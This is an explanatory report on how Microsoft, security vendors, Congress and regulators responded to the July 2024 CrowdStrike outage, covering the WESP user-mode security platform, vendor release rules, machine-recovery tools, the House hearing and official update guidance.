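In December 2009, while settling a European competition case about web browsers, Microsoft gave the European Commission an undertaking on interoperability, or how well other companies' products work with its own. Microsoft's announcement (2009) lists Windows, Windows Server, Office, Exchange and SharePoint as covered. In the undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised other companies the same interoperability information "on an equal footing as other Microsoft Software Products". Security vendors had won a more specific concession that October,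 when Microsoft (2009) agreed to disclose certain interfaces that its own security products used.

The equal-footing clause requires equal treatment but sets no particular level of access. People often describe it more broadly, as a European rule that Microsoft must keep the kernel open. *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*, an article from the summer of 2025, refers to an "EU requirement to open up the kernel to security vendors". Under the clause, Microsoft could not keep useful interfaces for Defender alone. But the clause would seem to permit it to close the kernel to all security products, including Defender, and offer every vendor the same interfaces in user mode. That would have been a large undertaking for Microsoft too, since Defender also uses kernel drivers.

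Microsoft gave the undertaking without admitting wrongdoing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009) reported that the Commission would monitor the undertaking's effects and consider them in its open investigation. This continuing legal risk gave Microsoft good reason to be cautious about shutting competitors out, even where the undertaking's text might have allowed it.

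Apple acted much faster. It introduced new security interfaces for macOS and gave vendors a year to adopt them. According to Sophos, the next major release then removed kernel access for every vendor. Sophos spent the transition year rewriting its product while customers kept using the old version.

Microsoft would find Apple's approach hard to copy. Apple makes its own computers and, unlike Microsoft, does not sell a rival to Falcon. Windows runs on machines from many manufacturers, and organisations keep old versions for years. Sophos had a similar problem on Linux when it replaced its own kernel driver, Talpa, with a standard interface called fanotify. Linux distributions adopted fanotify at different times, so Sophos had to maintain both for a while. Security vendors now face the same double work on Windows, because a product that uses WESP on Windows 11 will still need its drivers on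 older versions.

### From the summit to the release

Microsoft met security vendors and government officials from the United States and Europe on 10 September 2024, less than two months after the outage. Microsoft's summary of the meeting lists problems that a new platform would have to solve, including performance outside the kernel, protection against tampering, and the signals that security products need.

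In June 2025 Microsoft announced that a private preview would open the following month to some members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its partner programme for security vendors. Microsoft was offering an alternative to running in the kernel, and vendors had not committed themselves to leaving the kernel altogether. Some press coverage wrongly gave the impression that Microsoft was about to ban antivirus products from the kernel.

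The platform became generally available almost 28 months after the outage. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce reliance on kernel drivers and sets no date for removing them.

### How the platform works

Some code still has to run in the kernel, since only the kernel can stop an operation before it happens. Under WESP that code is a single Microsoft driver, wesp.sys, which all participating products share. It contains no detection rules of its own. Each security product supplies its rules from user mode, as follows:

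1. The product connects to wesp.sys and identifies itself. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, an analysis of the driver's code, found that the driver checks the program's credentials and whether it is a protected process.
2. A Microsoft software library translates the product's rules into a compact form. This happens in user mode, and the product then sends the result to the driver.
3. When a program tries to do something that a rule covers, such as starting another program, Windows calls wesp.sys before carrying out the request.
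4. The driver applies the rules and either allows the operation or blocks it.
5. The driver can also send a notification to the product, which can then investigate further in user mode.

According to Microsoft, the platform's first release covers areas such as the file system, processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the things programs use, including other processes. Before a program can act on a process, it has to obtain a handle, which specifies what the program may do. DbgMan found that a rule can remove permissions from a handle, which would let a security product stop malware from obtaining the right to shut the product down. DbgMan counted 45 types of event in total, including activity on named pipes, the feature involved in the July 2024 crash.

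The compact rules are decision diagrams, which work through a series of yes-or-no checks. Suppose a vendor wants to stop Microsoft Word from starting PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, because attackers sometimes hide an instruction to do this in a document. The driver would check whether the event is a program starting, then whether Word is starting it, and then whether the new program is PowerShell. If all three are true, the driver blocks the operation. Otherwise, it moves to the next rule or allows the operation.

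This form is safer than ordinary program code because it has no loops. In a standard diagram of this kind, the driver evaluates each question at most once before reaching an answer. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, but the driver evaluates at most 20 questions each time it uses the diagram. A vendor's rule therefore cannot make the kernel run an endless calculation.

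Linux has a related technology, eBPF, which lets companies load small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. Sophos uses it to monitor activity, but considered its restrictions too tight for a Windows version that would also block operations. Microsoft's rules can block operations, but are presumably less flexible than eBPF programs in other ways.

Adrian (2026), in *The Windows Endpoint Security Platform From the Outside*, contrasts WESP with the common older design, in which a driver asks a user-mode service for a decision and the program has to wait for the reply, so a slow or frozen service also holds up the program. With WESP, the kernel already has the rules and can decide without asking the service. Notifications go through separate queues with limited memory, so a flood of events should not exhaust the machine's memory, though a security product might miss some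 events.

Microsoft also built in recovery mechanisms that are supposed to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble while Windows is starting. Microsoft describes them only in general terms. Without them, a bad rule could cause the same kind of restart loop as Channel File 291.

### Who is adopting it

Eight companies, including Microsoft, have announced products that will use the platform:

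| Company | Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Bitdefender Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027 (preview) |
| ESET | ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
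| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI | TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

These vendors are few compared with the 637 companies in msuiche's count, but their plans matter more because they are large. The dates indicate little about how much of each product will move. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, describes the change as partial and expects the products to rely far less on kernel drivers. Bitdefender is starting with its free antivirus program and plans broader availability in early 2027.

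Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, welcomed WESP as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". This suggests Falcon will keep a kernel driver and use the platform for additional functions. That is consistent with ESET's position at the 2024 summit, where the company called it imperative that "kernel access remains an option".

### Would the July 2024 update still have crashed Windows?

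The answer depends on where CrowdStrike put the Content Interpreter, the part of the sensor that looked for a 21st value among 20.

If the interpreter had run in a user-mode service, Windows would almost certainly have ended the service when it tried to read invalid memory, and kept running along with other programs. The service might have restarted and crashed again at the next named-pipe event. But the machine would have stayed online, so it could have downloaded the corrected file unless the crashes also stopped the component that fetches updates. Nobody would have needed to start the machine in safe mode or look for a BitLocker key.

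Customers would still have lost some or all of Falcon's protection until the correction arrived, possibly on millions of machines at once, and attackers might have noticed. That would have been a serious security incident, but airlines could have kept checking in passengers.

CrowdStrike could instead have turned the detection rule into a WESP rule. The platform defines what information each type of event contains, so a rule that referred to information an event does not contain should have failed during translation, in user mode. If a similar mismatch had still reached wesp.sys, Rust, the language Microsoft used to write the driver, would have provided some protection. By default, Rust checks that an array entry exists before reading it, and halts the program if it does not, instead of reading whatever lies next in memory. But a halt inside a kernel driver can still stop the whole machine,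 so Rust makes this type of crash less likely without ruling it out.

If CrowdStrike had adopted WESP for other tasks but left the interpreter in its own kernel driver, the update would still have crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's customers would therefore benefit from knowing which component will read new content once Falcon supports WESP, but Ionescu's statement does not specify this.

CrowdStrike could also have avoided the outage without WESP by following the existing advice to keep kernel sensors small. *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* quotes the security expert Florian Roth, who argued in 2025 that most modern vendors already ran their detection logic in user mode and kept only a few components in the kernel. He regarded CrowdStrike as the exception and Microsoft's initiative as largely cosmetic. But even a small driver can have bugs, and a shared platform could remove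 the need for hundreds of companies to write their own drivers.

### Faults that would remain

WESP offers little protection against a valid rule that blocks the wrong thing. If a vendor's rule against a piece of malware is too broad, it could also match a program Windows needs to log users in. The translation would still succeed because the rule's form is valid, and the kernel would then block the program.

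A faulty security update can disrupt computers without making a driver read invalid memory. In April 2010, a McAfee update mistook svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, for a virus, and many Windows XP machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

With WESP, the startup recovery might restore a machine that such a rule had stopped from starting. It would be less likely to help if Windows started normally and the rule then blocked a hospital's patient-record program. Windows would not register this as a failure, since security products normally block programs. Staged release is the better defence against this, as long as the early rings include machines that use the program.

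Microsoft's driver, wesp.sys, is also a new point of failure, because a bug in it could affect the customers of every vendor that relies on it, rather than those of a single vendor. Microsoft's estimates after the outage imply that there are more than 850 million Windows machines. The change is probably still worthwhile, because one driver that many companies examine and test is likely to have fewer dangerous bugs than hundreds of separate ones. But it makes it more important that Microsoft release its own updates carefully.

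### What vendors could lose

At the time of the 2024 summit, Sophos described eight facilities that Windows could offer to reduce the need for kernel drivers. They make a useful test of the first release:

| What Sophos suggested in 2024 | WESP in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allow or block access to files | Covered |
| Allow or block access to the registry | Covered |
| Monitor and control processes | Covered, at least for many actions |
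| Inspect and control network traffic | Not among the areas Microsoft named; the older Windows Filtering Platform covers part of it |
| Block unauthorised kernel drivers | Not among the areas Microsoft named |
| Attach lasting, tamper-proof notes to files and processes | Not among the areas Microsoft named |
| Insert the vendor's code into other programs, or an equivalent | Not among the areas Microsoft named |
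| Protect the security product from tampering | Partly, through control of handles and existing protected processes |

Microsoft's list of areas is not exhaustive, so the platform may offer more than the table shows, but a company like Sophos probably cannot remove all five of its drivers yet. The lack of control over other drivers may be the most serious gap, because a malicious driver can shut down a security product that runs entirely in user mode. Windows blocks a list of known vulnerable drivers by default, but Microsoft manages that list, and vendors would like to decide for themselves which drivers to block.

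Prepared rules can also easily stop Word from starting PowerShell, but they are harder to write for ransomware because each step may look normal. A program opens a document, writes to it and renames it, much as a word processor would. Sophos looks for suspicious patterns across such steps, including cases where the ransomware encrypts a copy and then replaces the original with it. If a product can detect these patterns only from notifications, some files may be lost before it recognises the attack and adds a rule to stop it. A product with its own driver can delay each suspicious write while it checks for an attack.

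That older method also adds delay, which is one reason WESP may turn out faster for simple rules. Suppose that programs on a busy server open 5,000 files a second, and that asking a user-mode service about each one takes 40 microseconds. Together, the programs would spend 0.2 seconds waiting in every second. Rules that the kernel can apply directly avoid most of that wait. The performance objection is therefore weaker against WESP than against a design that sent every decision to user mode, although a product with thousands of complicated rules could still slow a machine down.

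ESET's main concern was future attack techniques. When attackers invent a technique that leaves traces in an unexpected part of Windows, a vendor with a kernel driver can start monitoring that part as soon as it has written and tested the code. A vendor that depends on WESP may have to wait until Microsoft adds a new type of event. This is a good reason to keep some kernel access, at least until Microsoft has shown how quickly it responds to requests for new event types, but a much weaker reason to read routine content updates in the kernel.

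### Microsoft as referee and competitor

Microsoft decides what WESP can do and also competes with the companies that use it. Less than three weeks before the platform's release, Lefferts (2026) promoted Microsoft's place among the leading suppliers of endpoint security to large companies in *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader in the 2026 Worldwide Modern Endpoint*. Msuiche noticed a similar promotion in August 2024, within weeks of the outage, when a Microsoft vice president published a chart ranking the company first in market share.

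Roth suspected that Microsoft was using CrowdStrike's mistake to persuade customers that other companies' kernel access was dangerous and that Defender was the safer choice. Even without that motive, Microsoft has an advantage because it chooses which events to offer and when to add new ones, and its own security team might learn of changes before competitors do. Microsoft also gives MVI members access to protected processes, and DbgMan's analysis indicates that the driver takes this status into account. So Microsoft appears to influence both which companies can use the platform fully and what it offers them.

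Cimpanu reports that major security companies that compete with Microsoft took part directly in designing the platform, and interprets this as Microsoft's way of avoiding accusations that it favours its own product, Defender. Bitdefender says it has contributed since the private preview. The platform could even help competition, because a small company that no longer has to write and maintain kernel drivers can spend more on detecting attacks.

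Keeping the kernel open is a stronger safeguard than consultation, because a vendor that finds WESP inadequate can keep using its own driver. However, competition may then keep every vendor in the kernel. A vendor that gives up its driver makes its customers' machines less likely to crash, but a rival that keeps its driver can advertise deeper visibility, and customers may struggle to judge how much that visibility is worth.

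If Microsoft Defender uses the same interfaces as other products and gives up its privileged drivers, Microsoft will have a strong incentive to fix the platform's gaps, and competitors will have less reason to suspect favouritism. Microsoft plans to release only a preview of Defender on WESP in early 2027, after Bitdefender and Sophos are due to release their versions. If the finished product still needs its own kernel drivers to work well, other vendors can reasonably insist on keeping theirs.

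## Rules for vendors and repair of machines that cannot start

Most security products will keep some code in the kernel for years, so Microsoft has also tried to make faulty updates rarer and easier to repair. Both efforts are part of the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which it announced in November 2024. Microsoft now requires antivirus vendors to release updates gradually, and Windows 11 can fetch a repair over the internet when it fails to start. But outsiders have little way to check whether vendors follow the rules, and the repair tool is off by default on the kind of machine that crashed in July 2024.

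### What driver certification leaves out

Windows normally loads a kernel driver only if it has a digital signature that Windows trusts. To get one, a vendor submits the driver to Microsoft's certification programme. Microsoft scans each submission for malware and requires the vendor to run a standard set of tests, the Hardware Lab Kit. Each signature matches one exact version of the driver, so a vendor that changes the code needs a new signature.

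Replacing a channel file leaves the driver's signature valid, so CrowdStrike broke no rule by sending out new content that Microsoft had not examined.

Microsoft could in theory certify content as well. That would probably have stopped Channel File 291, but CrowdStrike alone would have had to submit about 4,000 updates a year, and each would have reached customers later.

Microsoft also tightened certification in April 2026 by withdrawing trust from drivers signed under an older scheme, in which outside certificate companies vouched for the driver's maker. It exempted a limited number of widely used drivers through an allow list. The change closes a way around certification but does not address content updates.

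### Version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative

For content updates, Microsoft relies on the release rules of its partner programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI). According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), MVI 3.0 requires vendors to release product updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the effects, and test their incident response procedures. The rules do not ban kernel drivers.

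Version 3.0 took effect on 1 April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), antivirus vendors must meet its requirements to keep their signing rights for Windows antivirus drivers. A vendor without those rights could not release a new version of its driver, even to fix a bug.

David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for operating-system security, called the programme "binary" in the CRN interview *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*. A vendor either meets a requirement or loses its partner status and the access that comes with it. Microsoft also appears to take that status into account for its new user-mode platform, so a vendor that gave up its kernel driver would still need Microsoft's approval.

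In practice Microsoft has been more flexible. When Weston spoke, about a year after the outage, dozens of vendors had met the requirements. Others were still working on them, some because they had to change their code or architecture. Microsoft evidently gave these vendors more time, which was sensible if they were making progress, since cutting them off would have hurt their customers.

In a Microsoft announcement in June 2025, CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards. WithSecure said it had improved its release practices to comply, and SentinelOne said it had followed such practices for years. The rules seem to have changed what some vendors do, though the evidence is the vendors' own statements.

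### What Microsoft can enforce without a law

Microsoft's rules were in force less than nine months after the outage, sooner than most legislatures could have acted, and they apply to members in every country.

The weakness of these rules is the penalty for breaking them, which is the loss of signing rights. If Microsoft withdrew CrowdStrike's rights, CrowdStrike could no longer repair faults in its driver, and the customers the rules are supposed to protect would suffer first. CrowdStrike would also have an obvious complaint that Microsoft was shutting out a competitor. The threat is much less believable against a vendor that protects more than half of the Fortune 500 than against a small one.

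A regulator could fine a vendor in proportion to the failure. Microsoft could make its penalties more proportionate by including milder ones, such as publishing the names of vendors that miss a requirement, but it cannot make a vendor compensate the victims of an outage.

Microsoft also judges its own product, Microsoft Defender. Microsoft's *Build a foundation for modern digital resilience* (2025) lists Defender among the products whose makers committed to safe release practices at the September 2024 summit. Microsoft says it tests Defender updates internally and then releases them in stages, but customers have to take its word for this, as they do with other vendors.

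Outsiders have little information to judge by. Microsoft's list of membership criteria, which seems to predate version 3.0, requires vendors to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to pass an independent laboratory test every year. The laboratories mainly measure how well a product catches malware (one of them, SKD Labs, requires a score of at least 98.5%), so a product could pass even if its maker sent every update to all customers at once.

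Some vendors have published accounts of how they release updates. WatchGuard, an American security company, wrote *Microsoft AMDR* to demonstrate its compliance with MVI. The document describes four release channels: internal testing, a staging channel, a "Friends & Family" group that includes a few customers, and general release. WatchGuard can pause a release if its software fails to load on some machines. But the document gives no group sizes or waiting times. It mentions the files that carry detection data only when discussing tampering, so it is unclear whether they pass through all four channels. CrowdStrike's critical omission before July 2024 was that it did not release such files in stages.

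CrowdStrike does not publish its bake time for early adopters, but customers can estimate it. They can put one computer on early access and another on general availability with no delay, then record when each receives the same update. The gap should roughly equal the bake time. The laboratories that already test these products could do the same for other vendors that have an early channel, and publish the results.

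If both computers always received updates at the same moment, the vendor would need to explain why. A gap of several hours would be encouraging, but it would not prove that anyone examined the telemetry in that time or that a bad result would have stopped the release. Someone would need to inspect the vendor's records to establish that.

### Extending the rules to other drivers

In May 2026 Microsoft introduced the Driver Quality Initiative, which covers drivers for all kinds of hardware. Thousands of companies contribute to tens of thousands of Windows driver families, according to Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026). Microsoft wants to move many of these drivers to user mode or replace them with its own, vet driver makers more strictly, and remove outdated drivers from Windows Update. It will judge drivers by their effects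 on performance, power use and heat as well as by crashes.

The first changes came that summer. Microsoft now applies its existing blocklist of files known to cause problems when a company submits a driver for signing, instead of later in the process, according to its *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*. Microsoft also planned to introduce Cloud-Initiated Driver Recovery in September 2026 so that it could return machines to an earlier version of a faulty driver without any action by the user or the manufacturer.

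Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft launches cloud-initiated driver recovery for remote rollback of faulty updates* reports that the recovery feature works only for drivers delivered through Windows Update. It would not have helped in July 2024, because CrowdStrike delivered Channel File 291 from its own cloud.

The larger changes will take years. At a conference in November 2026, a Microsoft engineer said Wi-Fi drivers would start moving out of the kernel in 2027, and WinFuture's *WLAN, Kameras & Co* (2026) reports that cameras will follow in 2028. Graphics drivers will stay in the kernel because they would otherwise be too slow. Microsoft also plans to start enforcing limits in 2027 on how kernel drivers use the memory of ordinary programs and on which memory a device can reach. These limits address different mistakes from the one in July 2024, when a driver followed a bad pointer. Microsoft is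 also preparing compiler options that isolate a driver from the rest of the kernel, which might keep more kinds of fault from spreading, but WinFuture gives no enforcement date.

In October 2026 Intel became the first hardware maker to release drivers that follow some of the initiative's early practices, according to InternetUA's *Intel почала впроваджувати нові вимоги Microsoft до драйверів Windows 11* (2026). These changes should reduce crashes in general, but the release rules in MVI remain the main safeguard for security content.

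### Quick Machine Recovery

In August 2025 Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which is supposed to spare IT staff the repair visits they had to make in July 2024. It works as follows:

1. Windows fails to start two times in a row.
2. The machine starts the Windows Recovery Environment instead, a small separate system for repairs.
3. The recovery environment connects to the network and searches Windows Update for a fix.
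4. If Microsoft has published one, the machine downloads and installs it. Otherwise the machine offers the user the older recovery options, or waits and searches again if an administrator has chosen that setting.
5. The machine restarts. If Windows still does not start, the process begins again.

Weston, who led Microsoft's response to the outage, told CRN that with this tool Microsoft could have deleted the faulty channel file through Windows Update. Some customers had to send people to oil rigs by helicopter. He was describing what the tool could have done, though, and much depends on how each machine is set up. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* gives these defaults:

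| Windows 11 edition | Search for a fix online | Number of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Home | On | One |
| Pro, not managed by an organisation | On | One |
| Pro, managed by an organisation | Off | None |
| Enterprise and Education | Off | None |

CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, so most of their machines probably fall in the last two rows. If the July outage happened again and administrators had kept the default settings, someone would still have to repair most of the crashed machines by hand or with other tools.

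Microsoft has a reason for this default, since many companies want to approve every change to their computers. In November 2026 it let administrators manage these fixes through Windows Autopatch, its service for automating updates. Approval is manual unless the administrator chooses otherwise, according to Microsoft's *Granular controls for multiple updates in Windows Autopatch* (2026). Approving a fix takes far less time than repairing a thousand computers in person. But the organisation should turn on the online search beforehand, because a machine that cannot start cannot receive new settings in the usual way.

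Organisations that turn the tool on should also set it to keep searching, because the first search may come before a fix is available. On 19 July 2024, a machine using the tool that crashed at 04:30 UTC would have searched within minutes, almost an hour before CrowdStrike replaced the file and presumably well before Microsoft could have published a fix. If it had searched only once, it would have found nothing, and someone would have had to restart it later.

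The tool has other limits:

- **Network.** It supports wired connections and Wi-Fi networks with an ordinary shared password. Many companies use Wi-Fi that identifies each device by a certificate. In November 2025 Microsoft said that support for this was coming.
- **Encrypted disks.** Microsoft's documentation for the tool does not explain how it handles BitLocker. A fix that deletes a file from an encrypted disk must first unlock the disk, and if someone had to type in a recovery key, much of the benefit would be lost.
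- **Older systems.** The tool requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, so an airport terminal that still runs Windows 10 gets no help from it.
- **Rare faults.** Microsoft has to diagnose the problem and write a fix. It would surely do so for 8.5 million machines, but perhaps not for a fault that affects only 850.

Administrators can rehearse a recovery with a simulated crash, but only on machines enrolled in Microsoft's programme for testing early Windows versions. The rehearsal can show that the procedure works on such a machine, but not that Microsoft would have a fix ready in a real outage.

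### Remote recovery by the customer's own staff

Remote recovery lets customers repair machines without waiting for Microsoft to write the fix. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that Intune, its service for managing company computers, would show administrators which machines had entered the recovery environment and let them send repair scripts to those machines.

Sending repair scripts to machines that cannot start could have saved a great deal of work in July 2024. A short script can delete the faulty channel file, and a hospital could have sent one to all its connected machines as soon as it had CrowdStrike's instructions. The same method works for a fault that affects only one organisation, which Microsoft is unlikely to fix.

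Microsoft also announced two stronger remedies that administrators could start from Intune. Point-in-time restore returns a computer to its exact state at an earlier time, such as the evening before a bad update. Cloud rebuild reinstalls Windows from the internet and brings back the user's files and settings from online backups. Rebuilding takes longer and depends on good backups, so it makes sense mainly when a script or a restore has failed.

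Companies that manage their computers with another product may get similar tools. Microsoft's *Recovery Remote Management Overview* (September 2026) describes how other management services can connect to the recovery environment and repair machines remotely.

Remote recovery also creates a new risk, because an intruder who took over an administrator's account might be able to run harmful scripts on thousands of crashed machines. A mistake in a repair script could also do widespread damage, such as by deleting the wrong files. Administrators can guard against mistakes by first trying the script on a few crashed machines, which should take only minutes.

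## What Congress and regulators asked for

Public authorities began responding to the outage within days. A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, the US Department of Transportation investigated Delta Air Lines, and cybersecurity and financial agencies published advice on safer updates. But the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not appear to have since adopted any binding rule that makes software companies release updates in stages.

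### One witness

On 22 July 2024, three days after the crash, Representatives Mark Green and Andrew Garbarino wrote to George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive. Their letter for the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) gave the company two days to schedule a hearing. The committee wanted Kurtz to testify, but CrowdStrike replied that Adam Meyers was the appropriate witness, according to the committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

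The subcommittee on cybersecurity, which Garbarino chaired, held the hearing on 24 September. The House Homeland Security Committee had listed Meyers as the only witness, so nobody from Microsoft, an airline or a hospital gave evidence. The week before, Kurtz had spoken privately with Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat.

Meyers apologised and answered questions under oath for about an hour and a half. He runs CrowdStrike's threat intelligence, which studies attackers, and he could not answer some questions about the company's software and customer support. These included how many validators had checked the July file and what help the company had given rural communities. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), includes CrowdStrike's later written replies but does not contain either answer.

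### The questions about testing

Meyers compared the failure to moving a chess piece to a square that does not exist. The analogy explains why the sensor crashed but not why the file passed its checks.

Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the file had failed its test and been released by accident. Meyers said it had tested as "clean or good". He also told Representative Carlos Gimenez that staff had followed the company's process, so following it more strictly would not have prevented the crash.

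Luttrell concluded that CrowdStrike's mistake was testing its rules individually instead of together. Meyers did not correct him, but the validator would presumably have passed the July rules even if CrowdStrike had tested them together.

After the hearing, Green asked about a Semafor report in which almost two dozen former employees accused CrowdStrike of putting speed before quality. The company denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. This denial is hard to reconcile with its own root cause analysis, which describes several missing tests. Green also asked how many complaints employees had made in the past year about quality control, but CrowdStrike gave no number.

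### Whether AI released the update

Green first asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Meyers replied that AI "was not responsible for making any decision in that process" and described the release as standard procedure, but he did not say who had made the decision.

Green asked again in writing how much CrowdStrike relied on AI or automation to update its products, and told the company to be specific. CrowdStrike's full answer was "The July 19 incident was not caused by AI."

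There is no good reason to doubt that sentence, because the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values fully explains the crash. But it doesn't answer the question about automation. An automated validator had approved the file, and the public still doesn't know whether a person also had to approve each release, or what that person would have reviewed.

### The argument over the kernel

Representative Laurel Lee asked whether CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage by running "this kind of update" in user mode. Meyers answered by defending the use of the kernel in general, as a way to stop attacks and resist tampering. He later cited Scattered Spider, a criminal group that regularly tries to gain kernel privileges to disable security tools.

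When Lee pressed him, Meyers called the kernel "the most effective way" to do this work. CrowdStrike went further in its written replies, saying that security products for Windows "require kernel access".

Meyers also pointed out that programs can crash in user mode, though he agreed with Swalwell that such a crash would do less damage.

None of this explains why the sensor had to interpret new detection rules in the kernel, which was closer to Lee's question. Meyers did not offer to move that work out of the kernel.

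### Six promises

Meyers listed six changes in his written statement. All six had appeared in the root cause analysis CrowdStrike published seven weeks earlier, so the hearing produced almost no new commitments, though it put the existing ones on the record under oath.

| Change | State before the hearing | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the number of inputs matches | In the build process from 27 July; a wider validator check due on 19 August | CrowdStrike's own statements |
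| Test more cases | Announced in the root cause analysis | CrowdStrike's own statements, including its July 2025 account of a testing lab |
| Give customers control over content | First controls available by 6 August | Public documentation of the settings, which customers can try for themselves |
| Release content in stages | Listed as complete on 6 August | Documentation shows early access and general availability, but CrowdStrike has not disclosed ring sizes or bake times |
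| Add checks while the sensor runs | Written on 25 July; hotfix due by 9 August | CrowdStrike told the committee in writing that the checks were in place |
| Hire outside reviewers | Two firms already engaged | CrowdStrike's written replies mention the reviews but give no findings |

CrowdStrike's promise to give customers control over updates is the easiest to confirm, because any administrator can change a setting and see what happens. The public has to rely on CrowdStrike to confirm that it has kept most of its other promises.

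An independent investigation could have filled some of these gaps. Swalwell asked whether the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that had examined a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, should review the outage. Meyers promised full cooperation but did not say whether the board should investigate.

The list also included no promise about repair. When Representative Mike Ezell asked how CrowdStrike would avoid another difficult recovery, Meyers talked about customers choosing when to receive updates. The crash-loop detection CrowdStrike reported in July 2025 therefore went beyond what it had told Congress.

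Members mentioned two bills of their own, both about staffing. Green's was meant to reduce the shortage of cybersecurity workers, and Representative Tony Gonzales had proposed a reserve corps of experts for major incidents. As members described them, neither bill would have changed how companies release software. This was the only hearing on the outage then scheduled, according to *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec on global outage* (2024), an article on Rep. Morgan Luttrell's website.

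### The investigation of Delta

Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, opened an investigation into whether Delta, which had used CrowdStrike's software, was obeying the law and looking after its passengers. *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* (Koenig, 2024) reported that the airline was still struggling on the fourth day. Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026).

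The department closed the case in November 2025 without seeking a penalty, but the decision became public only on 15 June 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*). The department said its review had found that Delta issued refunds promptly, helped adequately with baggage and assisted disabled passengers appropriately. It also directed Delta to provide adequate customer service, including timely notice of the right to a refund.

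In 2024 the department had reported a "high volume of consumer complaints" about Delta. Complaints alone do not prove that an airline broke the law, so the later finding may be right. But the department was also easing penalties on other airlines at the time. In December 2025 it waived an $11 million fine on Southwest over its 2022 breakdown. An outsider cannot tell how much of the finding was due to the evidence about Delta and how much to the change of policy.

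A fine might have encouraged airlines to restore their systems faster or treat stranded passengers better, but it would have done little to improve software updates, because the investigation did not cover how CrowdStrike released Channel File 291.

### Official advice on releasing updates

CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) published the most relevant official document, *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), in October 2024. The ACSC (2024) introduced the guide by referring to the CrowdStrike outage. At the hearing, Garbarino had named CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, among the federal bodies that the outage hit.

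The guide recommends much the same sequence that CrowdStrike had just adopted, and suggests an emergency stop. It also advises companies to set acceptable error rates in advance and to treat near misses as incidents. Most importantly, it applies these steps to "all code and configuration changes", so a company that followed it could not exempt detection rules by arguing that they were only data.

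The agencies want vendors to let customers control when they update, but warn that customers who delay may miss important security fixes. They would prefer that vendors release updates more carefully, so that customers have less reason to wait. This is sensible because a vendor can run a canary release on behalf of thousands of customers who could not each run a good one themselves.

But the guide is voluntary, and companies choose their own standards. It sets no minimum canary size or bake time. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed to it, which probably made it practical but also made it unlikely to include much they weren't already willing to do.

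Germany's federal cybersecurity office said on 29 July 2024 that it was working with CrowdStrike and Microsoft on measures to prevent a repeat, including finding the root cause and making customers' systems more resilient, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024). Like the American and Australian agencies, the office worked with the companies and did not impose a release procedure.

### Rules that bind the customers

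Financial firms in Britain face binding rules, but the rules concern their own services. The Financial Conduct Authority published its lessons from the outage on 31 October 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *CrowdStrike IT Disruption*, 2024). In *CrowdStrike outage*, the regulator reported minimal harm to consumers and advised firms to test updates before installing them and to "consider phasing releases across user groups".

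The authority only suggests phasing updates. Its binding rules, which predate the outage, gave firms until March 2025 to make sure they could keep important services running through severe but plausible disruptions. A bank might do this by running its payment system on two operating systems, so that a faulty Windows update could not stop both. It could also press CrowdStrike for better terms, since the authority suggests reviewing vendors' contracts after an incident. But the authority describes many of these vendors as unregulated, and its rules do not require them to change anything.

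The US government took a similar approach with its own computer systems. In January 2025 the White House (2025) announced an order requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to produce guidance on deploying software updates "securely and reliably". President Trump's order that June kept the requirement and set a deadline of 2 September (Federal Register, 2025).

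On 27 August 2025, NIST finished revising its catalogue of controls, the safeguards that organisations can apply to their systems. One new control is to investigate and draw up a plan of action when an update fails. Another is to design systems to keep critical functions running during an attack. NIST acknowledged the same conflict between speed and caution that CrowdStrike faces.

However, NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* states that the revision did not change the baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The new controls therefore remained optional additions to all three.

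The baselines already included a control that requires organisations to test updates for side effects before installing them. But the accompanying discussion, as it appears in STIGViewer's *Flaw Remediation*, lets an organisation decide that testing is unnecessary or impractical for "simple malicious code signature updates". An agency could easily have put CrowdStrike's frequent detection updates, including Channel File 291, in that category. NIST revised the discussion in 2025, so the current wording may be different.

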